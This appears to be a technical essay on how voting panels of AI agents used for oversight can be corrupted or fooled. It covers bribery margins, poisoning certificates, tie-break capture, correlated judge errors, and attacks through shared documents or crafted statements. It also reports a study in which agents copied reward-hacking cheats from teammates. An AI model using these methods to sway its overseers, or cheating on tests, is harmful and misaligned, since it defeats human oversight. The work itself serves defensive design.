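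Subtraction no longer works when verdicts with too few votes don't count. The table uses the rule from the earlier panel of 20, where a verdict needs three votes to count and the action goes ahead if the two approving verdicts hold at least 60% of the active votes.

| Approve | Approve with logging | Hold | Reject | Approving share | Result | Margin | Margin without the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
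| 8 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 44% | Blocked | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 39% | Blocked | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 72% | Goes ahead | 1 | 2 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 65% | Goes ahead | 2 | 2 |

The panel with 72% support is easier to overturn than the one with 65%, so a designer who looks only at the share of support would misjudge which decision is safer. If one "approve with logging" agent on the 72% panel votes "hold" instead, the logging verdict stops counting, "hold" starts to count, and support falls to 10 of 18 active votes, or 56%.

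Barr and colleagues' algorithm for buying whole votes finds these margins in polynomial time if every vote costs 1. For an action that goes ahead, the designer treats "hold" and "reject" as the coalition and finds the cheapest way to give that coalition more than 40%.

Adding agents increases the margin much faster when the panel leans clearly to one side. Xia proves that if votes are independent draws from a fixed distribution in which every ranking is possible, the margin under many common rules almost always grows in proportion to either the number of voters or its square root. In a simple majority vote where each agent has a 70% chance of rejecting, the typical margin is about 20 for 100 agents and 2,000 for 10,000. With a 50% chance, the typical margins are only about 4 and 40.

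### Why auditors want bribery to be easy

Election officials in many American states compare a random sample of electronic votes with paper records. In a risk-limiting audit, they can check fewer votes when the margin is wider, because a wrong result requires at least as many wrong votes as the margin. The organiser of a panel could also have people review a random sample of verdicts. Suppose a reviewer always recognises a false verdict, and the organiser accepts a 5% chance that the sample contains none of the false ones. On a panel of 20, the organiser then needs 19 reviews for a margin of one, 12 for a margin of three and nine for a margin of five.

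Rivest, Shen and Xia (2011), in *Complexity of Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules*, list the desired complexity as "low" for computing the margin of victory and "high" for bribery, although the two calculations are nearly the same. They also use an example with 29 voters to show how much the margin can depend on the voting rule.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
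|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | B | C |
| 15 | B | A | C |
| 4 | C | A | B |

Under plurality, B leads A by five votes and the margin is three. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes, so C's four votes go to A. B then wins by only 15 to 14, and the margin is one.

In larger elections, the margin under instant-runoff voting can be very hard to compute. Xia proves that even deciding whether the margin is one is NP-complete, both for instant-runoff voting and for ranked pairs. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is NP-hard to estimate the instant-runoff margin to within a factor only slightly smaller than the number of voters. This also makes it harder to keep votes private. One way to stop people from inferring individual votes is to add a little randomness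 to the announced winner, which is safe only if the margin is large enough. Hillebrand and colleagues prove that under instant-runoff voting no fast method can be as accurate as privacy allows, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

Computational hardness probably hinders an auditor more than a briber. A briber who finds a plan that changes five votes can use it, even if changing two would be enough. An auditor who finds the same plan knows only that the margin is at most five, and has to rule out every smaller plan before calling the result safe against fewer than five changed votes.

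Auditors have some ways around computational hardness. Blom, Teague and colleagues, in *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins*, find exact instant-runoff margins with a search that discards whole groups of possibilities at once. Dey and Narahari (2015), in *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling*, show that auditors can efficiently estimate the margin from a sample of votes, even under some rules where finding it exactly is NP-hard. A panel of 20 agents with four possible verdicts is small enough to need neither method.

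### Certified voting ensembles

Machine-learning researchers use the margin to protect image classifiers against poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. In 2021 Levine and Feizi introduced Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides the training data into separate groups, trains one classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote. Tampering with one training example can affect only one classifier and so change at most one vote.

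Suppose that 61 of 100 classifiers label an image "cat", 30 label it "dog" and nine choose other labels. Each vote that moves from "cat" to "dog" narrows the 31-vote gap by two. After 15 such changes "cat" still leads by 46 to 45, so the label is certain to survive tampering with any 15 training examples. The certificate, 15, is one less than the margin of victory.

Run-Off Election, which Rezaei and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a second round in which every classifier votes between the two leading labels. To change the result, an attacker has to keep the winning label out of the second round or make it lose there. Rivest and colleagues' algorithm for computing the margin under plurality with a run-off checks the same two possibilities. Each classifier has to provide more than its top label, because a classifier whose top label isn't a finalist must still rank the two finalists.

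Both methods make the worst-case assumption that a single tampered example is enough to change a classifier's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate, for each classifier and each label, how many training labels an attacker would have to change to make the classifier choose that label. Suppose three classifiers say "cat", two say "dog", and changing any "cat" vote takes at least four false training labels. The older certificate guarantees nothing here, because one changed vote could alter the result. The new one guarantees that the result survives three false labels.

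This is bribery with prices that depend on where the vote goes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues solve it in polynomial time by looking only for the cheapest way to make some other label overtake the current winner. They can ignore the remaining labels because if a third one ends up ahead of both, the result has still changed. Moving a vote from the winner to the challenger closes the gap by two, and any other useful change closes it by one, so they only need a table of the cheapest way to close the gap by each amount.

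For idealised networks of infinite width, it is possible to calculate exactly how many false labels would change a classifier's vote. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, ten classifiers for which this number was known withstood up to 26.5% more false labels, for the median test image, than 1,000 classifiers under the worst-case assumption. No comparable calculation exists for a large language model, but the result suggests that a designer may gain more from making each member's vote harder to change than from adding members.

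The certificates also depend on keeping the data separate. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to networks of linked items, where tampering with one item must not change which group another belongs to. A panel whose members all read the same document has no such separation, so an attacker may need far fewer attacks than the number of votes that have to change.

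### When corrupted members are the majority

Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, show how a few corrupted agents can capture a vote by exploiting its tie-break. Ten agents voted on whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. Five of the eight honest agents voted "insufficient" and three voted "support". The two corrupted agents also voted "support", which produced a 5–5 tie. The published tie-break favoured "support", so the system certified the wrong verdict.

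Xu and Ounis now require a lead of at least one vote. This prevented the capture in their test, but it would not always do so. If the honest agents had split four for "insufficient", three for "support" and one for "refute", the same two corrupted agents would have given "support" a lead of one.

A guarantee against f corrupted agents requires a lead greater than f, which is at least three votes here because f is two. Removing two votes cannot close a gap of three, so the winning verdict is also the most common one among the honest agents. To guarantee that the result would have been the same if the corrupted agents had voted honestly, the lead has to be at least five, because each replaced vote can close the gap by two. Xu and Ounis kept the weaker requirement so that fewer votes would end without a decision. They report that at most 4% of verdicts at a lead of one differed from the honest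 agents' choice.

No margin helps if a majority of the agents are corrupted and all return the same wrong verdict. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that this limit applies to every rule that uses only the final answers and treats all agents and all answers alike. Suppose three of five agents are honest and give the right answer, while the other two give the same wrong one. A rule that can cope with two corrupted agents must usually pick the answer with three votes. If three agents are corrupted instead, the wrong answer gets three votes and the right one gets two. Because the rule treats all agents and answers alike, it must then usually pick the wrong answer.

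An oversight panel can get around this proof by treating "approve" and "reject" differently. If approval takes q of n votes and the honest members agree, up to q − 1 corrupted members cannot force a bad action through, and up to n − q cannot block a good one. These two numbers always add up to n − 1. A panel of 20 agents that requires 11 approvals can withstand 10 corrupted members who want approval and 9 who want rejection. If it requires 15 approvals, it can withstand 14 who want approval and 5 who want rejection. If it requires unanimity, it can withstand 19 who want approval but none who want rejection.

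A strict approval requirement can block correct outputs even without an attacker. In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), committees of up to six language models reviewed database queries and accepted only those that every member approved. Some were more cautious than others but accepted far fewer correct queries, since each added judge could veto a query.

### Scores instead of votes

Many panels of language models return scores, which the designer averages. One extreme score can then do more damage than one false vote. If three judges score an answer 2, 3 and 40 on a scale that should end at 4, the average is 15.

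*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) models such failures with a contamination rate α for each judge. With probability 1 − α the judge's score comes from a distribution centred on the true score, and with probability α it can come from any distribution. Under this model the error of the average has no upper limit, however many judges there are. Their method, RoPoLL, replaces the average with the geometric median, the point whose total distance from the judges' scores is smallest. When each judge gives a single number, this is the ordinary median, which is 3 in the example.

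The geometric median keeps the error bounded as long as the average contamination rate is below one half. Beyond that, corrupted judges can imitate a group of honest judges who agree on a different score, and no method can distinguish the honest group from the corrupted one. A panel of three can withstand only one corrupted judge on any given answer.

Acharya and colleagues tested committees of three, drawn from 13 open models, on three sets of rated answers. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the individual scores with false ones. The average and RoPoLL differed most when the false scores were far outside the scale. On one set, with 40% of scores corrupted, the typical error was about 4,951 for the average and 9.2 for RoPoLL. However, a simple range check would have caught almost all of these false scores, and even an error of 9.2 makes the result useless on a scale from 0 to 4. RoPoLL's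 error is probably this large because two or more of the three judges are corrupted in 35% of cases at that rate.

The more informative test used false scores within the scale. Each answer had several ratings, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the corrupted judges set each one to the minimum or maximum at random. With 30% of scores corrupted, RoPoLL reduced the typical error of one committee from about 1.45 to 1.18. When every false score was zero or the mirror image of the true one, the two methods differed by at most 0.3. Without corruption, RoPoLL's error was at most 6.4% higher than the average's, so a panel that has to report scores can use it to guard against corruption with little loss of accuracy.

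RoPoLL adds nothing to a panel that only approves or rejects on the basis of one score. With an odd number of judges, the median risk score is above a cut-off exactly when most of the judges' scores are, so the median gives the same decision as a majority vote. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) also distinguishes estimating a hidden score, which is RoPoLL's aim, from reaching a verdict under a fixed yes-or-no rule. RoPoLL can do more than a vote only if the judges rate several qualities on a common scale and the honest ratings cluster around a true value.

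### Reasoning in turns

*The Consensus Trap* tests a method that can succeed even when most agents are corrupted. Five agents take turns extending a single answer, adding at most 100 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, so an honest agent can correct a mistake before the others continue. The group produces five answers this way and takes a vote among them.

The corrupted agents received a private message that expressed confidence in a particular wrong answer. The experiments covered five models and six sets of mathematics and logic problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on one problem set, which involves tracking seven objects as they change places.

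| Model | Majority vote, two of five corrupted | Majority vote, three of five corrupted | Taking turns, three of five corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.0 | 0.8 | 89.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 95.3 | 92.2 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 69.5 | 14.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 89.9 | 54.4 | 92.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 86.7 | 71.9 | 73.4 |

Majority voting collapsed with Llama 3.3 but was barely affected with Llama 4 Scout, which often ignored the message. Averaged over all models and problems with three or four corrupted agents, taking turns scored 25.1 percentage points higher than majority voting and 21.1 points higher than a debate in which agents read each other's complete answers before revising their own. In a speed test with one model, taking turns took about 10% longer than majority voting.

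With one or two corrupted agents, taking turns was on average no better or worse than voting, but results varied widely. With two, switching from voting to taking turns lowered Qwen2.5 Coder's score from 81.2% to 64.1% on one set of mathematics problems and raised Qwen3's from 67.1% to 95.3% on a logic set. Some loss is unsurprising, because a corrupted agent can change only its own vote under voting, but can write text that every other agent reads when they take turns.

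Taking turns works if the honest agents' corrections outweigh the damage done by the corrupted ones. In a smaller test with two honest agents and three corrupted ones, each honest turn moved the shared text towards the right answer by an average of 0.352 in log-odds, and each corrupted turn moved it away by only 0.047, so the honest agents had more influence overall. But the corrupted agents followed a fixed suggestion and did not adapt their arguments to defeat the corrections. The problems also had answers that a careful agent could check, which may not be true of judgments about whether an action is safe.

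### Members that an attacker cannot change

A panel can also be safe because enough of its members cannot be swayed, like voters who would refuse any bribe. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proves this for panels with an odd number of models. Suppose an attacker can make any of a fixed set of changes to an input. If more than half of the models return the same verdict for the original input and every changed version, a majority vote also returns that verdict, because these models form a majority however the others vote.

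The models have to be stable and also agree with one another. If two of five models always approve and one always rejects, an attacker who controls the other two can still decide the result.

Agreement matters even more with a threshold. On the panel of 20, nine agents that always vote "reject" can block an action, because the approving verdicts can then get at most 11 of 20 votes, or 55%. If two of the nine always vote "hold" instead, an attacker who gets the other 11 agents to vote "approve" wins with 11 of 18 active votes, or 61%.

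The theorem assumes that a model would have returned the same verdict for every version of the input, which nobody can verify from the votes. Maloyan also points out that a panel's accuracy on ordinary inputs does not establish this assumption. A designer can test each model with attacks, but a model that withstands a thousand attacks may still fail on the next one.

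## Votes that change together

On the panel of 20, nine agents that always vote "reject" can block an action. If all nine run on the same base model, a hidden instruction that fools one of them will probably fool the other eight, so the attacker may need to find only one instruction that works.

Barr and colleagues' model cannot express this, because it adds up a separate price for each voter. Agents on a panel often share a base model, a system prompt or the documents they read, and an attack on any of these reaches every agent that uses it. The cost of changing every vote in a group S is then

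the lowest total price of any set of attacks that together reach every voter in S

This can be far below the sum of the separate prices, and nobody can work it out from the ballots alone.

Votes can also change together because agents read one another's verdicts. This differs from shared flaws, which make agents fail on the same cases even if they never communicate. Influence can spread even between agents that would have disagreed if asked separately.

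### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. Suppose n judges are equally reliable and the errors of every pair have correlation r, which is 0 if the judges fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same cases. If v is the variance of one judge's errors, the share of judges who are wrong has variance

(v ÷ n) · (1 + (n − 1)r)

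For m independent judges the variance would be v ÷ m. The two are equal when

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

and this m is the effective number of votes.

| Correlation r | 9 judges | 20 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 20 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies the formula to nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 votes. A second method that does not assume equal correlations gave 2.16.

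The majority was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. No stable way of weighting the votes closed more than 11% of the gap between actual and independent accuracy on any dataset. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so their unanimity is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

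Some of this comes from the items themselves, since people also disagree on many of them and the "right" answer is only the majority label. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 votes.

Voting can still help when the effective number is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, used 21 judge configurations that counted as about 2.6 votes, and the panel still outperformed every individual judge. The correlation was 0.53 between configurations from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so a model from a new family added more than a new prompt did. But family is an unreliable guide to correlation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93.

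### What pairwise correlation leaves out

Suppose three judges each wrongly approve 10 of 100 bad actions, and any two of them have four of those errors in common. The correlation between any two judges' votes is then one third, and the three judges count as 1.8 independent votes. Both panels below fit this description.

| Judges who wrongly approve | Actions, first panel | Actions, second panel |
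|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 78 |
| One | 6 | 18 |
| Two | 12 | 0 |
| Three | 0 | 4 |

Under majority vote, the first panel lets 12 bad actions through, more than a single judge does, and the second lets four through. If approval has to be unanimous, the first panel lets none through and the second still lets four through. The effective number of votes is the same in all these cases.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that, in general, individual error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often three or more models all fail together. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Because 17 failures is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

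Chen explains the excess with a common shock. With probability π a question defeats every model, and otherwise each model fails independently with probability a. All m models then fail together with probability

π + (1 − π) · aᵐ

Adding models shrinks only the second term. On an oversight panel, π would be the share of actions whose danger no current model detects, so a larger panel would miss them too.

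Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a similar limit for questions whose difficulty varies smoothly. In their model, each AI has a hidden score that is partly common to all of them, and it errs when the score is low. If each AI has accuracy α and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of an ever larger panel approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) ÷ √ρ)

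where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 80% and ρ = 0.5, a panel of any size is wrong at least 12% of the time.

The format of the question also matters. When Chen gave the models 79 science questions without a list of possible answers, there were ten that every model got wrong. With a list, there were almost none. A panel that picks from a list of verdicts may look safer by this measure, but only because at least one judge usually picks the right verdict by luck. This doesn't help unless the voting rule can identify that judge.

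### The same wrong answer

Wrong votes do less damage when they are scattered among several options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies. Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would cluster on them too, but the effect on a vote is the same whatever makes an answer tempting.

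*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, against 0.905 for the best single model, and models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared errors are probably only part of the reason the vote scored lower than the best model, because the vote also gave the weakest model, which scored 0.577, as much weight as the best. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, which matters to a designer who doesn't know in advance which one is best.

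At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because if 15 people guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

The overseen agent can share the panel's errors too. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. They measured similarity after removing the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of those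 from a larger and more accurate Llama model. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

Choosing a more different overseer can backfire if the new one is less accurate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two overseers both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

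where p₁ and p₂ are the overseers' individual rates of accepting false claims. If both rates are 20% and r is 0.36, they both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but if the new overseer's own rate is 25%, the figure is 9.5% and most of the gain is gone.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same among 15 open models, whose verdicts they read from internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Joint acceptance rose slightly when they used a second method of reading the activations.

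The highest correlation is from *Unanimously Bullish*, in which Zhang (2026) asked three models separately for daily calls on large American stocks. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. When all three models made a call on the same stock, the calls were unanimously "buy" more than 95% of the time, so the models were nearly always right or wrong together, depending on whether the price rose. The result covers only one market over nine months, but three judges that approve almost everything would produce the same figure.

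These studies all measure ordinary errors, not the price of a bribe. The effective number of votes describes how a panel's errors vary over many cases, while a briber needs particular votes in one case. If a panel of 20 counts as three votes, that does not mean an attacker can control its decision by changing any three verdicts. Agents that make the same mistakes are probably vulnerable to the same tricks, but a designer has to test this by attacking them.

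### When agents see what others did

Suppose 11 agents vote one after another and a simple majority decides. Each agent would reject the action if asked alone, but would approve it if the two agents before it both approved. An attacker who changes the first two votes to approval gets all 11, while one who changes the last two gets only those two. If the agents could not see one another's votes, the attacker would have to change six to get a majority.

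*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of this kind of spread, though for cheating rather than votes. The study included 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Many agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions.

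In the first experiment, 7% of the agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents who saw a cheat that the record marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

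Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no work carried an "accepted" label. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. But on a second problem nobody in the networks cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

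No agent in these experiments voted on another agent's work, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Agents may also have copied a cheat because it gave them working code for a test they could not honestly pass, whereas a panel member gains nothing comparable by copying an approval. Vaid considers both this explanation and the possibility that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. The second explanation seems more likely to apply to a panel, where an agent that sees earlier approvals might infer what its operator tolerates.

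In the part of the study closest to oversight, an AI reviewer read 172 cheats and approved only one, although it was the same model as the agents that cheated. This is mildly reassuring about the reviewer. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, nearly always after the reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* urges caution in interpreting a real case in which agents picked up exploits from a message board. The agents probably found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

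A panel can block this channel by collecting every verdict before revealing any. That would not prevent shared errors, which Zhang's three models made without seeing one another's answers.

### Bundles that overlap

A panel of 12 agents that requires unanimous approval can withstand 11 corrupted members. Suppose all 12 would reject an action, but each relies on at least one of three documents, and a false statement in a document persuades all its readers to approve.

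| Document | Agents that read it |
|---|---|
| A | 1 to 6 |
| B | 7 to 12 |
| C | 1 to 4 and 7 to 9 |

An attacker who has to persuade the agents separately needs 12 attacks and has nothing to plan. An attacker who can attack the documents needs only two attacks, on A and B, but has to choose them carefully. C has the most readers, but an attacker who starts with it needs all three documents.

With a long list of documents, finding the fewest that reach every agent is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. The attacker's calculation was trivial before and is now intractable in the worst case, but the attacker needs only two attacks instead of 12. Even the careless plan takes only a quarter as many attacks as persuading the agents one at a time.

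*Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (Bulteau, Chen and colleagues, 2014) studies the corresponding problem for a chair who adds voters. Each unregistered voter x has a bundle κ(x), a set of voters that includes x. The chair can choose at most k voters, and choosing x adds everyone in κ(x). A voter in several chosen bundles still votes only once. A bundle might be a voter and the friends they persuade to come along in an election, or a coordinating agent and its sub-agents on a panel.

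Under plurality, adding voters one at a time is computationally easy. Bulteau and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard even when each voter brings at most one other. Their proof uses many options on the ballot, but if voters can bring larger groups, the problem is NP-hard even when the only options are "approve" and "reject".

The documents can illustrate the second proof. Each document becomes a leader who votes "reject", and its 12 readers become followers who vote "approve". Ten registered agents vote "reject", the chair can pay for two voters, and a tie counts as approval. Paying for a follower directly does not help, because each follower brings two extra "reject" voters.

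| Leaders added | Approve | Reject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 | 12 | Approved |
| B and C | 10 | 12 | Blocked |
| A and C | 9 | 12 | Blocked |
| C only | 7 | 11 | Blocked |

The chair succeeds only if the two leaders bring all 12 followers. Without bundles, the chair would have to pay for ten approving agents. Because the bundles overlap, the value of each one depends on which others the chair buys, and Bulteau and colleagues prove that the problem is W[2]-hard when k is the parameter. If the bundles did not overlap, the chair could count the votes each one gains and buy the best.

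The result also holds in the parliamentary model. With two parties and no threshold, a tie gives the coalition exactly half of the active votes, so the proof covers the joint objective with a target of one half. Barr and colleagues' algorithm for adding voters does not cover bundles that mix supporters of different parties.

Ordering the verdicts by strictness made most kinds of party control easy, but it doesn't make the chair's problem easy here. Bulteau and colleagues prove that the problem stays W[1]-hard when all voters rank the options along a line, even if each bundle contains exactly the voters whose rankings differ from the leader's by at most one swap. The problem becomes tractable on short ballots if voters with the same ranking always bring, and join, the same groups. Agents that share documents may not fit this pattern, since two agents with the same ranking may have read different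 things.

*On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (2017) calls bundles symmetric if x brings y exactly when y brings x. Agents that run on the same base model fit this description, but an agent whose verdict others read may influence them without being influenced in return. Bundles also represent influence only when one agent is enough to sway another. In the example of 11 agents voting in turn, changing only the first or only the second vote changes no other votes, but changing both changes the other nine.

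Options can also be grouped. Chen and colleagues consider elections in which adding or deleting one candidate automatically adds or deletes a whole group. For example, if a panel's chair switched off human review, every verdict that refers a case to a person would disappear at once.

On real panels, bundles often make the search smaller. If 20 agents run on five base models and the attacker targets models rather than individual agents, there are 32 subsets to check instead of about a million.

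### Messages that win some votes and lose others

An attack on something the agents share can also lose the attacker votes. In shift bribery, as defined by Elkind and colleagues, each voter has a separate price for moving the favourite up the ballot. In *Large-Scale Election Campaigns* (2016), Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues study a version in which one action changes many ballots, moving the favourite up on some and down on others.

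Suppose five agents vote on whether to delete some files, and approval takes four votes. Agents 4 and 5 rank "approve" first, and the other three rank it second. The attacker can add up to three statements to the request, each of which moves "approve" by one place for the agents listed. These effects add up, but "approve" can't rise above first place.

| Statement | "Approve" moves up for | "Approve" moves down for |
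|---|---|---|
| The files are temporary copies | 1 and 2 | 4 |
| The deletion is urgent | 3 | 5 |
| A backup exists | 3 and 4 | Nobody |

| Statements added | Agents that vote to approve | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 5 | 2 |
| Copies | 1, 2, 5 | 3 |
| Urgent | 3, 4 | 2 |
| Backup | 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| Copies and urgent | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Copies and backup | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| Urgent and backup | 3, 4 | 2 |
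| All three | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |

The claim about a backup gains the attacker one vote when used alone, but two after the attacker has mentioned temporary copies, because it then also wins back agent 4. An attacker who knew only the price of each vote could not have predicted this.

Shift bribery for one favourite is easy under plurality when votes are priced separately. Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues prove that with shared actions the problem is NP-hard in general and hard even to approximate, although they give algorithms for some restricted cases. An attacker with only ten statements to choose from can still test all 1,024 combinations.

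## From seat shares to decisions, and who runs the vote

If 30% of voters in a proportional election like a party that everyone else dislikes, the party should get about 30% of the seats, and nobody has made a mistake. An oversight panel usually has a different job. If 30% of its agents believe that a command deletes only temporary files when it deletes the sole copy of a database, those agents are wrong, and giving their view 30% of the influence has no benefit.

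### Votes on a question with a right answer

The best-known result about such votes is the Condorcet jury theorem, which concerns majority votes between two options, one of which is correct. As *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) explains, the classical version also assumes that the voters are equally competent, are more likely to be right than wrong, and decide independently. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches 1. The table shows how often a majority is right.

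| Agents | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 35% | 78% | 97% |
| 9 | 27% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 21 | 17% | 97% | Over 99.99% |

The first column could describe actions that an attacker has designed to look harmless, in which case adding agents makes the panel worse. Real agents also tend to fail together, so extra members help a real panel less than they do in the other two columns.

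Under the theorem's assumptions, the number of votes by which an option leads matters more than its share. If each agent is right with probability p, and the two options were equally likely to be right beforehand, an option that leads by d votes is right with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵈ)

With p = 0.7, the majority is right 84% of the time in an 11–9 vote and 99.98% of the time in a 55–45 vote, although it has 55% of the votes in both. Barr and colleagues' joint objective treats the two results as equal.

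Dissent is also normal on a good panel. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that the majority of 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time is almost certain to be right. Yet at least two advisers are on each side about 61% of the time. Proportional representation would entitle a minority like that to some seats in a parliament, although on a panel its votes are mostly random errors.

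An electoral threshold is hard to justify on these grounds because it throws away evidence. On the panel of 20, the two discarded votes for "approve with logging" are opinions that the action is acceptable. A high bar for approval makes more sense, since it lets through fewer bad actions in exchange for blocking more good ones. Suppose 20 independent agents, each right 70% of the time, vote to approve or reject. Raising the bar from 11 votes to 12 cuts the share of bad actions approved from 1.7% to 0.5%, and the share of good actions approved from 95% to 89%.

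Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption of such theorems. Some of a panel's questions may have no such option. How blunt a medical answer should be depends partly on what its readers want, and a panel that stands in for those readers has some reason to represent them proportionally. For questions of fact, proportionality wastes the panel's knowledge. Newberry and Ord favour a rule under which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Under that rule, a panel of any size whose members are each right 70% of the time is itself right 70% of the time.

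### Why a bloc's share is not its power

A council of AI agents also has to turn its seats into decisions. Suppose three blocs hold 8, 3 and 7 of its 18 seats, and an action needs 10 votes. No bloc can pass an action alone, but any two can pass one together. The bloc with three seats therefore has the same voting power as the bloc with eight.

Game theorists call this a weighted voting game. Each player has a weight, and a group of players wins if its total weight reaches a quota q. *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games* (2021) describes a group of classifiers in the same way, with a cutoff as the quota. A player is pivotal for a group that loses without that player and wins with them. With n players, a player's Banzhaf index is

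the number of groups of other players for which the player is pivotal ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

This is the probability that the player decides the result if every other player joins or stays out at random. Another measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, is the proportion of all the orders in which the players could join where the player turns a losing group into a winning one by joining. In the council, each bloc has a Banzhaf index of 1/2 and a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3.

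Small changes to the seats or the quota can have large effects.

| Seats | Quota | Banzhaf index of the first bloc | Second bloc | Third bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 7 | 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 9, 2, 7 | 10 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8, 3, 7 | 11 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8, 3, 7 | 12 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 8, 3, 7 | 16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

When one seat moves from the second bloc to the first, the third bloc loses half its power without losing a seat. With a quota of 12, the second bloc's three votes never change the outcome. With a quota of 16, all the figures are low because an action rarely passes, but any bloc can block it.

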